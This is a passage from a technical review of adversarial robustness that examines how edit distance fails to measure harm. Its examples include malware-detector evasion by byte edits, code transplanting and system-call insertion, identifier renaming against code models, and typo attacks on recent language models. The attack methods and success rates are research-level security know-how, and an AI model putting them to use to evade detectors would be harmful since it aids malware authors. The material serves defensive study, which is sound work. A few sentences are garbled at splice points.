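To study the consequences for defences, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, created the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example: the correct label changes but the model's answer stays the same. Their program took a handwritten digit, found a similar image of another digit and copied over some of the differences. It changed about 26 pixels on average in its successful L0 attacks. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit.

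Defended networks did worse on these images than an undefended one. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the digits that people now read differently. A network defended specifically against L0 changes agreed on 38%, because the defence had made it ignore changes that altered how people read the digit.

Certification did not prevent this problem. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered within that limit, it gave the original label for 96%, but its label matched people's for only 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, its label matched people's for 12%. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the right answer stayed the same throughout the permitted range. That range was very wide, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image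 into the same grey square.

The argument applies to any distance, including edit distance. Let t(x) be the smallest distance at which the correct label changes:

t(x) = min { d(x, x′) : the correct label of x′ differs from that of x }.

Let t(x) denote the distance from a text x to the nearest text with a different correct answer. A model that gives the same answer for every text within a radius of t(x) or more is wrong about at least one of them. If it is robust only within a smaller radius, it may still fail on harmless changes further away. For "He likes cats", with distance counted in words, t(x) is 1 and a harmless paraphrase is at distance 3, so no single radius avoids both problems.

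A better distance would have to put every input with the same correct label as an input x closer to x than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had it could take one labelled example from each class and correctly label any new input by giving it the label of the nearest example.

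### Why researchers still count edits

An alternative is to define an adversarial example as any input that the model gets wrong, however far it is from an original. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this definition has been hard to use because someone has to determine the correct label of every altered input. People can't label every sentence within a large edit distance of the original. Researchers who use a distance bound avoid this problem by assuming that every input within the bound keeps the original label.

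Edit distance also makes results reproducible. Two laboratories that use the same units and count the same edits will calculate the same distance, whereas human ratings vary with the judges and the wording of the question. When Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with GeneticAttack under identical restrictions, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often. TextFooler had the higher published success rate because it had looser restrictions on which replacements it could make. A fixed edit budget removes one such difference by holding attacks to the same limit on edits.

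The best argument for edit budgets is that they provide a minimum test of robustness. A model that changes its answer because someone added an "s" to "film" has failed at something simple, whether or not a reader would notice the "s". Passing doesn't show that a model can resist every attack readers would miss, because it may still fail on paraphrases or on hundreds of invisible characters.

This defence works only if the permitted edits preserve the label, and for some inputs a single edit can change it. A tester can estimate how often this happens by asking people to label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the originals. Sharif and colleagues likewise recommend combining distance measures with studies of human judgement.

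Training models to do well on such a test also risks making them miss real changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist very small changes, below 0.1 per pixel, were worse than an undefended network at recognising when a digit had really changed. These experiments used only images, but a text classifier that learns to ignore every single-word edit would also ignore the difference between "likes" and "hates".

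## What does edit distance measure when no person reads the input?

When the input is a program file, edit distance can stand for an attacker's effort or for how easily the file evades a scanner, but for some kinds of change it measures nothing that matters. Malware detection is the clearest case of input that no person reads. Victims run a file without looking at its bytes, and the altered file must still work and must fool other programs rather than people.

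Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, explain why the usual reasons for counting changes don't apply when no person reads the input. Those reasons hold for a review or a photograph because a person decides its correct label and may become suspicious on seeing it. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does, however many bytes the attacker has changed, and a change of 100 bytes need not be more obvious than a change of 10. For example, an attacker can rewrite a hidden comment in a web page at any length without altering how the page looks.

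Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, because the count shows how difficult an attack is and helps to compare defences. They studied Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and choose a specialised scanner for it. The version they attacked reads 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Changing 13 bytes in place fooled it in 90% of cases. Against an improved version, which Google has since deployed, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. These figures measure how well the model resists attack, but an attacker is free to change more than 50 bytes.

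### Distance as effort

Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of an attacker's effort. Many attacks on malware detectors proceed in rounds, each making a local change that keeps the program working. Edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so an attacker who wants to finish quickly has a reason to keep it small.

Their own tests show how far this argument holds. They ran five published attacks for up to 200 rounds each on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The table gives the median distance on one dataset of Windows programs and the success rates against the undefended network on two datasets. The attacks that move code or overwrite unused bytes had full access to the network.

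| Kind of change | Median distance | Success, first dataset | Success, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Altering an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Moving code within the file | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 94.1% |
| Overwriting unused bytes | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 96.0% |
| Appending content from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 76.2% |

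The two attacks that changed the fewest bytes almost never succeeded, which supports the idea that a small budget restrains an attacker. But all five attacks had the same limit on rounds, and their distances differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Distance may be proportional to effort within one attack, but changing a byte takes far more effort in some attacks than in others. Huang and colleagues accept that attacks that edit millions of bytes arguably fall outside an edit budget. A byte budget is therefore a reasonable measure of effort only for an attacker who has already chosen one kind of change.

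Researchers still limit the size of changes. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) assumes that attackers can't make arbitrarily large changes because their resources are limited. It also lets them increase the measured features of a file but not decrease them, since adding material is easy and removing it may break the program. The ban on decreases follows from how programs work, while the size limit depends on the resources the attacker is willing to use.

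### Distance and scanning rules

Many scanners look for patterns specified by rules. In YARA, a widely used tool of this kind, each rule lists byte patterns and text strings, with a condition that sets which must occur and sometimes where (*GenTI*, 2026). Huang and colleagues ran a rule set from the security company Nextron Systems on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. They conclude that an attacker could evade most rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes.

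An attacker may have to change far fewer bytes than the number that trigger a match. One rule in *AutoPYara* (2026) requires five patterns of about 16 bytes each, about 80 bytes in total, so changing a single byte in any pattern prevents the match. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026) gives a similar example from WannaCry, ransomware that spread in 2017. One branch of an antivirus signature looks for two text strings in the file and stops matching if one of them loses its last letter.

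Evasion is harder than the 83% suggests for other reasons too. The figure counts matches, not files, so an attacker whose file matches several rules has to break every match. A pattern may also lie in code that the program needs, where a careless edit would stop the program from working.

Even so, the finding helps interpret a bound of 128 bytes. A learned detector that provably gives the same output under any 128 edits withstands changes large enough to defeat most individual rule matches. It is therefore less fragile than the rules, but an attacker who can edit 128 bytes can often edit many more.

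### Long changes that cost little

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call the size of a change "insignificant" for malware. They contrast malware with a bank's logo in a fraudulent email, which has to look genuine to the recipient and so becomes less useful to the attacker when heavily altered. Malware stays just as useful after large changes to its bytes, provided that it still works.

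The difficulty of changing a program depends on the kind of change. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing an imported function requires the program's source code. A criminal who rents malware from its author may not have the source code, and may then find it easier to add a megabyte than to remove a few bytes.

Some papers on defences also rely on a size limit to keep the malware working. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) limits the norm of the change to ε and chooses ε "to preserve malware functionality". No such limit can do this reliably, because one wrong byte in an essential instruction can crash a program, while a million added bytes that never run can leave its behaviour unchanged.

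### Which changes keep a program working?

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate two places where an attack can happen. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model computes from them. An attacker who alters only the numbers may end up with a list that no working program could produce. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore set four constraints on attacks in the problem space:

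- **Available transformations:** the attacker has a way to make the change automatically.
- **Preserved semantics:** the program still behaves as it did before.
- **Plausibility:** the result looks like a genuine program to someone who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change survives clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code.

The second constraint is the hardest to check. *AsmRAG* (2026) counts a change as valid only if it preserves the program's observable actions, such as writing to memory or making requests to the operating system. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence as passing a chosen set of tests.

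Let V(x) be the set of all variants of a program x that meet the constraints. An attacker with no limit on edits can use any variant in V(x), while one with an edit budget of k can use only those that are also in the edit ball B_k(x).

*Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) warns that even minor changes to a program's code can stop it from running. Most of the edit ball therefore lies outside V(x). Suppose a file has 10,000 bytes and an attacker can safely change only 100 of them. If we substitute two bytes at random, the chance that both are safe is about 1 in 10,000. The attacker still has more than 300 million valid files to choose from, since each byte can take 255 other values. The valid variants also may not be near one another. In a diagram by Pierazzi and colleagues, they form two regions with invalid inputs between them.

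A certificate is still valid when the ball contains broken files. Huang and colleagues point out that a guarantee covering them is stronger than necessary, and that working variants are hard to specify. But broken files can make the certified radius smaller. If a detector misclassifies a file that cannot run, the radius has to stop short of that file, even though no attacker would use it. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that every working variant of a program may fail to evade a detector. Such a detector could look weak by edit distance and still stop every real attack that starts from that program.

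Variants in V(x) but outside the ball are a more serious problem, because the certificate doesn't cover them. One remedy is to define distance by function. Kuleshov and colleagues did this for DNA by setting the distance between sequences that encode the same protein to 0. Their attack on two neural networks replaced 9–10% of the letters, or up to about 40 in a sequence of 400, while keeping the distance at 0. It cut one network's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. The genetic code provides a short table of which replacements preserve the protein, but nobody can write such a table for all programs.

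Attackers can instead make only changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies code from harmless Android apps into a malicious one and keeps the added code from running. They tested it on DREBIN, a malware detector that records which components an app contains, and on a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, every app that the attack could process without a software error evaded both.

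The hardened detector forced the attack to change more features. But the altered apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the original detector, and adding the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by the size of the feature change had overestimated the hardened detector's robustness. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls their approach, transplanting harmless code, the most established way to meet these constraints on Android.

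### Limiting the kind of change instead of its size

If attackers can easily add content but not remove it, a defender can design a detector that additions cannot fool. Gimenez and colleagues replace the edit budget with a set M of permitted transformations. They write P ≤ P′ if transformations from M can turn program P into P′. A detector with score f and threshold τ is robust if

f(P) ≥ τ implies f(P′) ≥ τ whenever P ≤ P′.

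No permitted change can turn a detector's verdict from "malicious" to "benign" if permitted changes can only raise its feature values and a higher value never lowers its score. This holds for any number of added bytes.

The features have to be chosen carefully. Adding text to a program can only increase the number of readable strings in it, but can reduce the share of the text made up of a particular character, so an attacker could add text to lower a score that depends on such shares. Replacing one system function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second, so Gimenez and colleagues suggest a feature that adds the two counts together.

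This protection can make a detector less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier detector of this type for Windows malware raised many false alarms and lost 13% of its detection rate on average. The guarantee also fails if an attacker finds a way to remove something the defender assumed could not be removed.

### Counting instructions instead of bytes

For changes to code, edit distance matches what an attacker does more closely when it counts machine instructions instead of bytes. Huang and colleagues use a disassembler, a program that works out which bytes form each instruction. In their example, three consecutive instructions take up one, two and three bytes, so replacing all three can take six byte edits but only three instruction edits. Counting instructions also leaves out many broken files, because deleting half of an instruction is a permitted edit only when counting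 bytes.

Huang and colleagues obtained a median certified radius of 137 whether they counted edits in bytes or in instructions. An edit to one instruction can alter several bytes, so the same radius covers longer changes when it is counted in instructions.

Counting edits in instructions instead of bytes still does not capture whether the edited program is valid, because replacing one instruction can break a program just as a byte edit can. Bytes that belong to no instruction are still counted separately, so a megabyte of appended data still counts as about a million edits. There is also no fixed ratio between byte edits and instruction edits. Changing one byte may alter the length of an instruction, and the disassembler may then divide the following bytes differently, so a single byte edit can count as several instruction edits.

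### Sequences of system calls

Some detectors run a program and record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. *Tarallo* (2025) describes attacks on detectors that use similar sequences of calls on Windows. The attacker can only add calls, because deleting or changing an existing one would damage the program's function. An edit distance that counts only insertions therefore covers exactly the edits this attacker can make.

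In a small example from *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025), a program made seven system calls, and the altered version made the same seven in the same order with four more inserted. The insertion-only distance is 4. If the system offers 300 different calls, the insertion formula gives about 2.6 trillion sequences that are four calls longer and contain the original, though the extra calls must also not harm the program. All 80 publicly available exploit programs that the study altered this way compiled and got past the classifiers.

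A much larger number of insertions can have less effect. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested an intrusion detector that uses a language model to examine records of a computer's activity. Adding 1,000 fake events changed none of its results. Adding 4,000 reduced its correct detections only from 15 to 14 and raised its false alarms from 0 to 3. The two studies used different detectors and chose the additions differently, so they do not show which detector is stronger.

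Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that a defender may also be able to undo the insertions by filtering out calls that have no effect before the sequence reaches the detector. If so, distance should be counted on the filtered sequence, just as it should be counted on the converted text when a model converts text before processing it.

### Renaming variables in source code

The mismatch between edits and behaviour is clearest in source code. Changing a character at random often stops a program from compiling, but a variable can be renamed throughout without changing what the program does. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CodeBERT, a model used to detect defects in code. The model correctly found a defect in a short function, but missed the defect after an attack renamed the variable "nbits" to "mp3" and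 "inverse" to "CPUArchState".

Each name occurs twice in the function. Changing "nbits" to "mp3" takes five character edits and changing "inverse" to "CPUArchState" takes ten, so the altered function is 30 character edits from the original. The distance is four if the unit is a whole word, or two if all occurrences of a name count as one unit. Deleting the "s" from only one occurrence of "nbits" is a single character edit, but the function would no longer compile.

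Han and colleagues therefore count how many identifiers (the names programmers give to variables and functions) have been renamed. Their defence achieved an average certified radius of 1.63 identifiers. A character-level certificate would need a radius of 30 to cover the example above, and it would also have to cover a vast number of broken programs.

Renaming variables can hurt a code model's performance more than adding whole lines. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) tested code models on a standard set of programming problems. Most of the models handled added or rearranged statements better than changes to single words, such as variable names. An added statement usually takes more character edits than a short new name, so the number of characters edited was a poor guide to the damage. Renaming also hurt stronger models of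 the time. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only 64% and 62% of their original accuracy after renaming that preserved the programs' logic, and no other model tested kept more.

People do read source code, so an attacker may have reason to choose natural-looking names. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) prefers new names that resemble the old ones. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) simultaneously tries to fool the model, keep the new names close in meaning and minimise the number of character edits. It preserves the program's behaviour separately, by allowing only changes that are safe by design, so edit distance only helps choose among programs that already work.

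### Starting from a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should derive an attacker's limits from a real system. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from a dataset and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

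Gilmer and colleagues propose asking what the attacker's input has to achieve. Some inputs have to preserve content or avoid suspicion, as altered texts often do. Others, such as malware, only have to deliver a payload, and some attackers face no restriction at all. Malware writers can write any program that does the intended harm, so Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that they would limit themselves to small changes to a random sample from the defender's data.

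An attacker who can choose which malware to start from may not need to edit anything. Every detector misses some malware, so the attacker can try unaltered programs until one gets through, at an edit distance of zero. Gilmer and colleagues call a simple version of this the test set attack. They ask researchers to justify any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a defence that resists more edits but misses more unaltered malware makes this attack easier.

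They accept some limits on the attacker. An imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. They also praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that email filters associated with spam, and built a filter to resist this. A limit on character edits suits that attack because the recipient still has to recognise the misspelled word.

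## How well do language models withstand small edits?

Typos still reduce the accuracy of recent language models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 363 of 400 questions correctly, but only 326 after they mistyped one letter in a tenth of the words. The number of edits predicts such losses poorly, because some short changes ruin the answer while some long ones do no harm. This is partly because language models process text as tokens rather than characters, and changing one character can change several tokens.

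### How one character becomes several tokens

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. The designers build this list by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair in a large collection of text, so common words become single tokens while unusual strings stay split into several.

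Suppose a tokenizer's merge list has four merges, in this order: h + e, a + r, he + ar, hear + t. The word "heart" starts as h·e·a·r·t and becomes he·a·r·t, he·ar·t, hear·t and finally heart, a single token. If a typist hits "s" instead of "a", the first merge turns "hesrt" into he·s·r·t and no other merge applies, which leaves four tokens. The edit distance is 1 in characters but 4 in tokens, because turning one token into four different ones takes a substitution and three insertions.

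| "heart" becomes | Tokens | Distance in characters | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| hearth | heart·h | 1 | 1 |
| hear | hear | 1 | 1 |
| hesrt | he·s·r·t | 1 | 4 |
| herat | he·r·a·t | 2 | 4 |
| nothing (word deleted) | none | 5 | 1 |

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the same effect in five families of real tokenisers. Replacing one character changed the token sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 edits on average, and deleting a whole word changed it by 1.0 to 1.7. They also report that character changes disturb the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletions. This larger ratio compares changes to equal percentages of characters and words, and 10% of a text's characters is several times as many edits as 10% of its words.

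Tokenisers differ in how badly a typo breaks up a word. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that typos such as "doctro" for "doctor" tend to do more harm when a tokeniser has whole words as tokens, because the typo splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers with smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled words more consistently.

### Do broken tokens cause the errors?

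Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found that models lost more correct answers when an alteration added more tokens. They tested Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and chooses one of several options, such as a label for a customer's message. They altered the characters of 566 synthetic texts in 16 ways. One version of Laya lost 72% of its correct answers when they inserted an invisible space after every character, 57% when they replaced every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike, and 5.7% when they used look-alikes for only 10% of letters. Across the 16 alterations, the rank correlation between lost answers and growth in token count was 0.93 to 0.96 for three versions of the model, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly.

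Many of these alterations are large when measured by edit distance. Adding an invisible space after every character of a 200-character message, for example, takes 200 edits. The correlation also doesn't show that tokens are the cause, because heavier alterations generally change more characters as well as add more tokens.

Tao and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by training four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Three of them read tokens, and the fourth, CANINE, reads one character at a time. When the researchers replaced 10% of the text with random characters, CANINE kept 70% of its original score and the other three kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted 10% of the words instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

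A model can perform nearly as well when a text is split into unusual tokens. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B received Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. Its score fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8% to 76.8% on arithmetic. The text had not changed, so its edit distance from the original was zero in characters, even if it was large in tokens.

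Counting edits in tokens therefore doesn't reliably measure damage either. Tao and colleagues found that, at the same token distance, editing a word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as editing a character. Zhu and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B arithmetic problems with the kinds of mistake that scanning software makes. These mistakes split more words into fragments than swapping neighbouring letters did, yet the model solved 91% of the problems, compared with 79% after swaps and 95% with no changes. They conclude that fragments do harm mainly when they are rare in the model's training data.

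### Typos in recent models

The 400 questions for GPT-5.4 came from four tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, everyday physics, choosing how a passage continues, and school arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues changed 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, which is one edit, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, which is two. A 50-word question therefore contains about five typos. The table shows average accuracy over the four tests.

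| Model | Unaltered | Mistyped letters | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. When letters were mistyped, the model answered 303 questions correctly with reasoning on and 326 with it off. This gap of 23 questions is weak evidence for their conclusion, but reasoning clearly did not eliminate the model's fragility.

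Adding fillers such as "um" or "you know" to arithmetic problems barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy, which went from 84.5% on the unaltered problems to 84.0%. Single mistyped letters lowered it much further, to 70.6%, although each is a smaller edit than inserting "you know", which takes at least eight character edits.

Some of the losses in arithmetic may not be errors, because an edit can change the problem. Swapping the digits of "14", for example, gives "41", which usually changes the answer. When a swap hit a number, the models' previously correct answers became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it hit something else. Zhu and colleagues explain that a number, unlike a misspelled word, cannot be recovered from its context, but a model that correctly solves the altered problem has not made a mistake.

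*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, version dated October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models on six multiple-choice tests. The changes to the questions included typos, split or merged words and extra spaces, along with larger changes. For each group of changes, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy that any one change caused, averaged over the tests, in percentage points.

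| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Characters added at the ends | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A paraphrase usually takes many more edits than a typo, but it did less damage to all eight models. For the smaller Llama model, the most damaging change was adding characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question. Each figure is for the worst of several changes, so it exaggerates the effect of an ordinary typo. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2%.

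Larger or more accurate models are not always more robust. *LANTERN* (2026), a comparison of small open models, found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a digital assistant. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points when the requests contained typos, while the others lost between 6.9 and 26. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was the most accurate on clean requests but lost almost nine times as much. The study used a single random set of typos, so the order of the models could change with another set. Converting the text to lowercase, which can take many edits, had no measurable effect.

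These studies placed their typos at random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones. An attacker could therefore cause losses at least this large with the same number and kind of edits. The exact figures may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

An attack can also change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, prompted models to state their confidence as a percentage. Their attacks, some of which used typos, lowered the average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer too.

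### Similar distances with different effects in Arabic

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) reports both edit distance and accuracy, and its results show that the two are only loosely related. The study tested five models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. The table covers two of these models and three kinds of character edit, with edit distance as a percentage.

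| Edit | AraBERT: distance | AraBERT: accuracy | MARBERT: distance | MARBERT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94% | 0% | 99% |
| Vowel marks added | 15% | 2% | 28.5% | 94% |
| Similar-looking letters | 31% | 0% | 45% | 86% |
| Dialect spellings | 28% | 91% | 37% | 97% |

In the attacks on AraBERT, similar-looking letters and dialect spellings changed the tweets by almost the same distance, but the similar-looking letters reduced the model's accuracy to zero while the dialect spellings hardly affected it. MARBERT withstood all three kinds of edit much better, even at greater distances. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that it resists unusual letters because it was trained on a large, messy collection of tweets in many dialects.

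Whether the vowel-mark attack succeeds depends on how the text is processed before it reaches the model. The original tweets contained no vowel marks, so a program that deleted them all would restore every altered tweet exactly, and the attack would fail. Vowel marks can also change which word a group of letters spells, so some of the altered tweets may have a different meaning. The study checked this only with automatic similarity scores.

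### Spelling correctors and the rules that helped them

One defence is to correct the spelling before the model reads the text. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues placed a neural network in front of a classifier to guess the intended word for each misspelling. In 2020, Jones and colleagues proposed robust encodings, which sort words into groups so that a word and its likely misspellings usually fall into the same group. The classifier receives only the group, so most typos don't change its input.

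Both teams tested their defences against attacks that followed five rules:

- alter each word at most once;
- keep the first character of every word;
- keep the last character of every word;
- leave words of fewer than four characters alone;
- use only lowercase English letters.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed these rules in their 2024 paper on Charmer, the attack that tries characters in the most promising positions. The table gives Charmer's success rate against a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from SST-2.

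| Rules that the attack follows | Spelling corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except one change per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except keeping the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except keeping the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except sparing short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except lowercase letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

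Attacks that follow all five rules succeed against robust encodings only 0.96% of the time. When the attack may use characters other than lowercase English letters, its success rate rises to 98.09%. For example, it can then put a space inside a word, so a defence that handles one word at a time receives two fragments.

The defences also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences, from 92.43% to 88.53% with the spelling corrector and 83.94% with robust encodings. With no rules restricting its edits, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat the corrector, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT alone.

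The rules have a reasonable basis, since people can often read a word with wrong inner letters if its first and last letters are right. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that the rules keep every word readable, while an attacker only needs to preserve the meaning of the sentence as a whole. A reader can still understand a review with one illegible word.

An edit budget therefore has to state its side conditions. With an alphabet of 70 characters, 765 strings lie within one edit of "hello", but only 179 of them follow the five rules. For "not", the rules permit no change at all. If C(x) is the set of texts that follow the rules for an original x, the defences faced attacks from

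B_k(x) ∩ C(x),

which means the texts that are both within k edits of x and in C(x). Robustness on this smaller set says nothing about the rest of the edit ball. A claim that a model withstands one edit should specify which characters the attacker may use, where they may go, and whether the attacker may add or remove spaces.

Spelling correction has not helped newer models much either. Zhu and colleagues placed a spelling checker in front of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on arithmetic and on questions about passages, with 100 questions for each kind of typo. Depending on the test and the typo, the checker's effect ranged from four fewer correct answers to three more. Swapped letters caused particular trouble because the checker sometimes replaced the misspelled word with the wrong dictionary word. When the model rewrote the questions itself, its accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73%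 to 13% because it also rewrote the information it needed to answer them.

They then built a repair program that replaced unusual fragments with the nearest dictionary word. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, but did not significantly improve any of the four models on either of the two tests. A wrong correction can do more harm than a typo, because the result looks like normal text. No corrector can restore a changed digit without other clues, because "41" is as valid a number as "14".

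### Training on edited text

Adversarial training instead changes the model itself. An attack alters the training texts, and the model learns to give the correct answer for the altered versions too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one BERT model on SST-2 with single-character edits from Charmer and another with word replacements from TextGrad. They then attacked each model with single-character edits from Charmer or word replacements from TextFooler.

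| Training | Accuracy without attack | Success of one-edit attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer reduced the success of one-edit attacks by more than two-thirds but did not help against word replacements. Training with TextGrad helped against word replacements, but the success rate of character edits rose slightly, from 64.02% to 67.34%. That rise may be chance, since results varied by about five points between training runs.

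Attack success rates count only the texts that a model classified correctly before the attack. Across all texts, Charmer's training raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from about 33% to about 69%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by 5 points. If all errors are equally bad, the training is worthwhile when an attacker alters more than about one text in eight.

### A robust text encoder for CLIP

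In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied adversarial training to CLIP, the model that matches text with images. CLIP converts both into vectors and compares them. Image generators and other systems also use its text encoder, the part that produces the vectors for text, so a more robust encoder has to produce nearly the same vectors as the old one. Their method, LEAF, minimises

Σ max ‖ f₀(x) − f(x′) ‖²,

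where f₀ is the original encoder, f is the new one, and the sum runs over the training captions x. For each caption, the maximum is over the altered captions x′ in B₁(x) ∩ C(x), that is, those within one edit that also obey a side condition. The new encoder therefore learns to give a misspelled caption the vector that the old encoder gave the correct one. Training used 80,000 captions and the faster attack that the researchers had built for this purpose.

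The side condition is that an edit must not create a new English word. Without it, the encoder would learn to give "cat" and "car" the same vector, although they describe different pictures. Training the text encoder without this condition reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the condition, accuracy stayed much closer to 74.7%.

The researchers tested LEAF on AG-News, without the restriction on new words, using a version of CLIP whose image encoder was already robust. Before training, the model classified 78.7% of the unaltered texts correctly, and 44.5% when Charmer could make one edit. After training, these figures were 78.0% and 63.2%. The attack's success rate fell from 43% to 19%, close to the 20% for BERT, but with much less loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't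 show that LEAF is the better method.

LEAF trained the encoder only on single edits, but the encoder was also more accurate than the original with two to five edits. Training with random edits raised one-edit accuracy by 9.9 points, about half of the 18.7 points gained by training with the attack.

The robust encoder also made image search more accurate when queries were attacked. Abad Rocamora and colleagues edited search queries so that their vectors moved towards those of unrelated texts. With two edits to the query, the original CLIP ranked the right picture first 30.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the version with robust encoders for text and images. Without an attack, the figures were 49.1% and 48.7%. The drop without an attack was greater for a larger version of CLIP, from 60.6% to 56.0%. The researchers did not test word replacements or attacks that alter the text and the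 image together.

### Does the protection carry over to other edits?

Tao and colleagues found that training on random typos also helps larger language models. It made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 19% more accurate on film reviews with 30% noise and did not change its accuracy on clean reviews. In their experiments with sentence-similarity models, training on character noise helped only against character noise, while training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors helped against both character and word changes.

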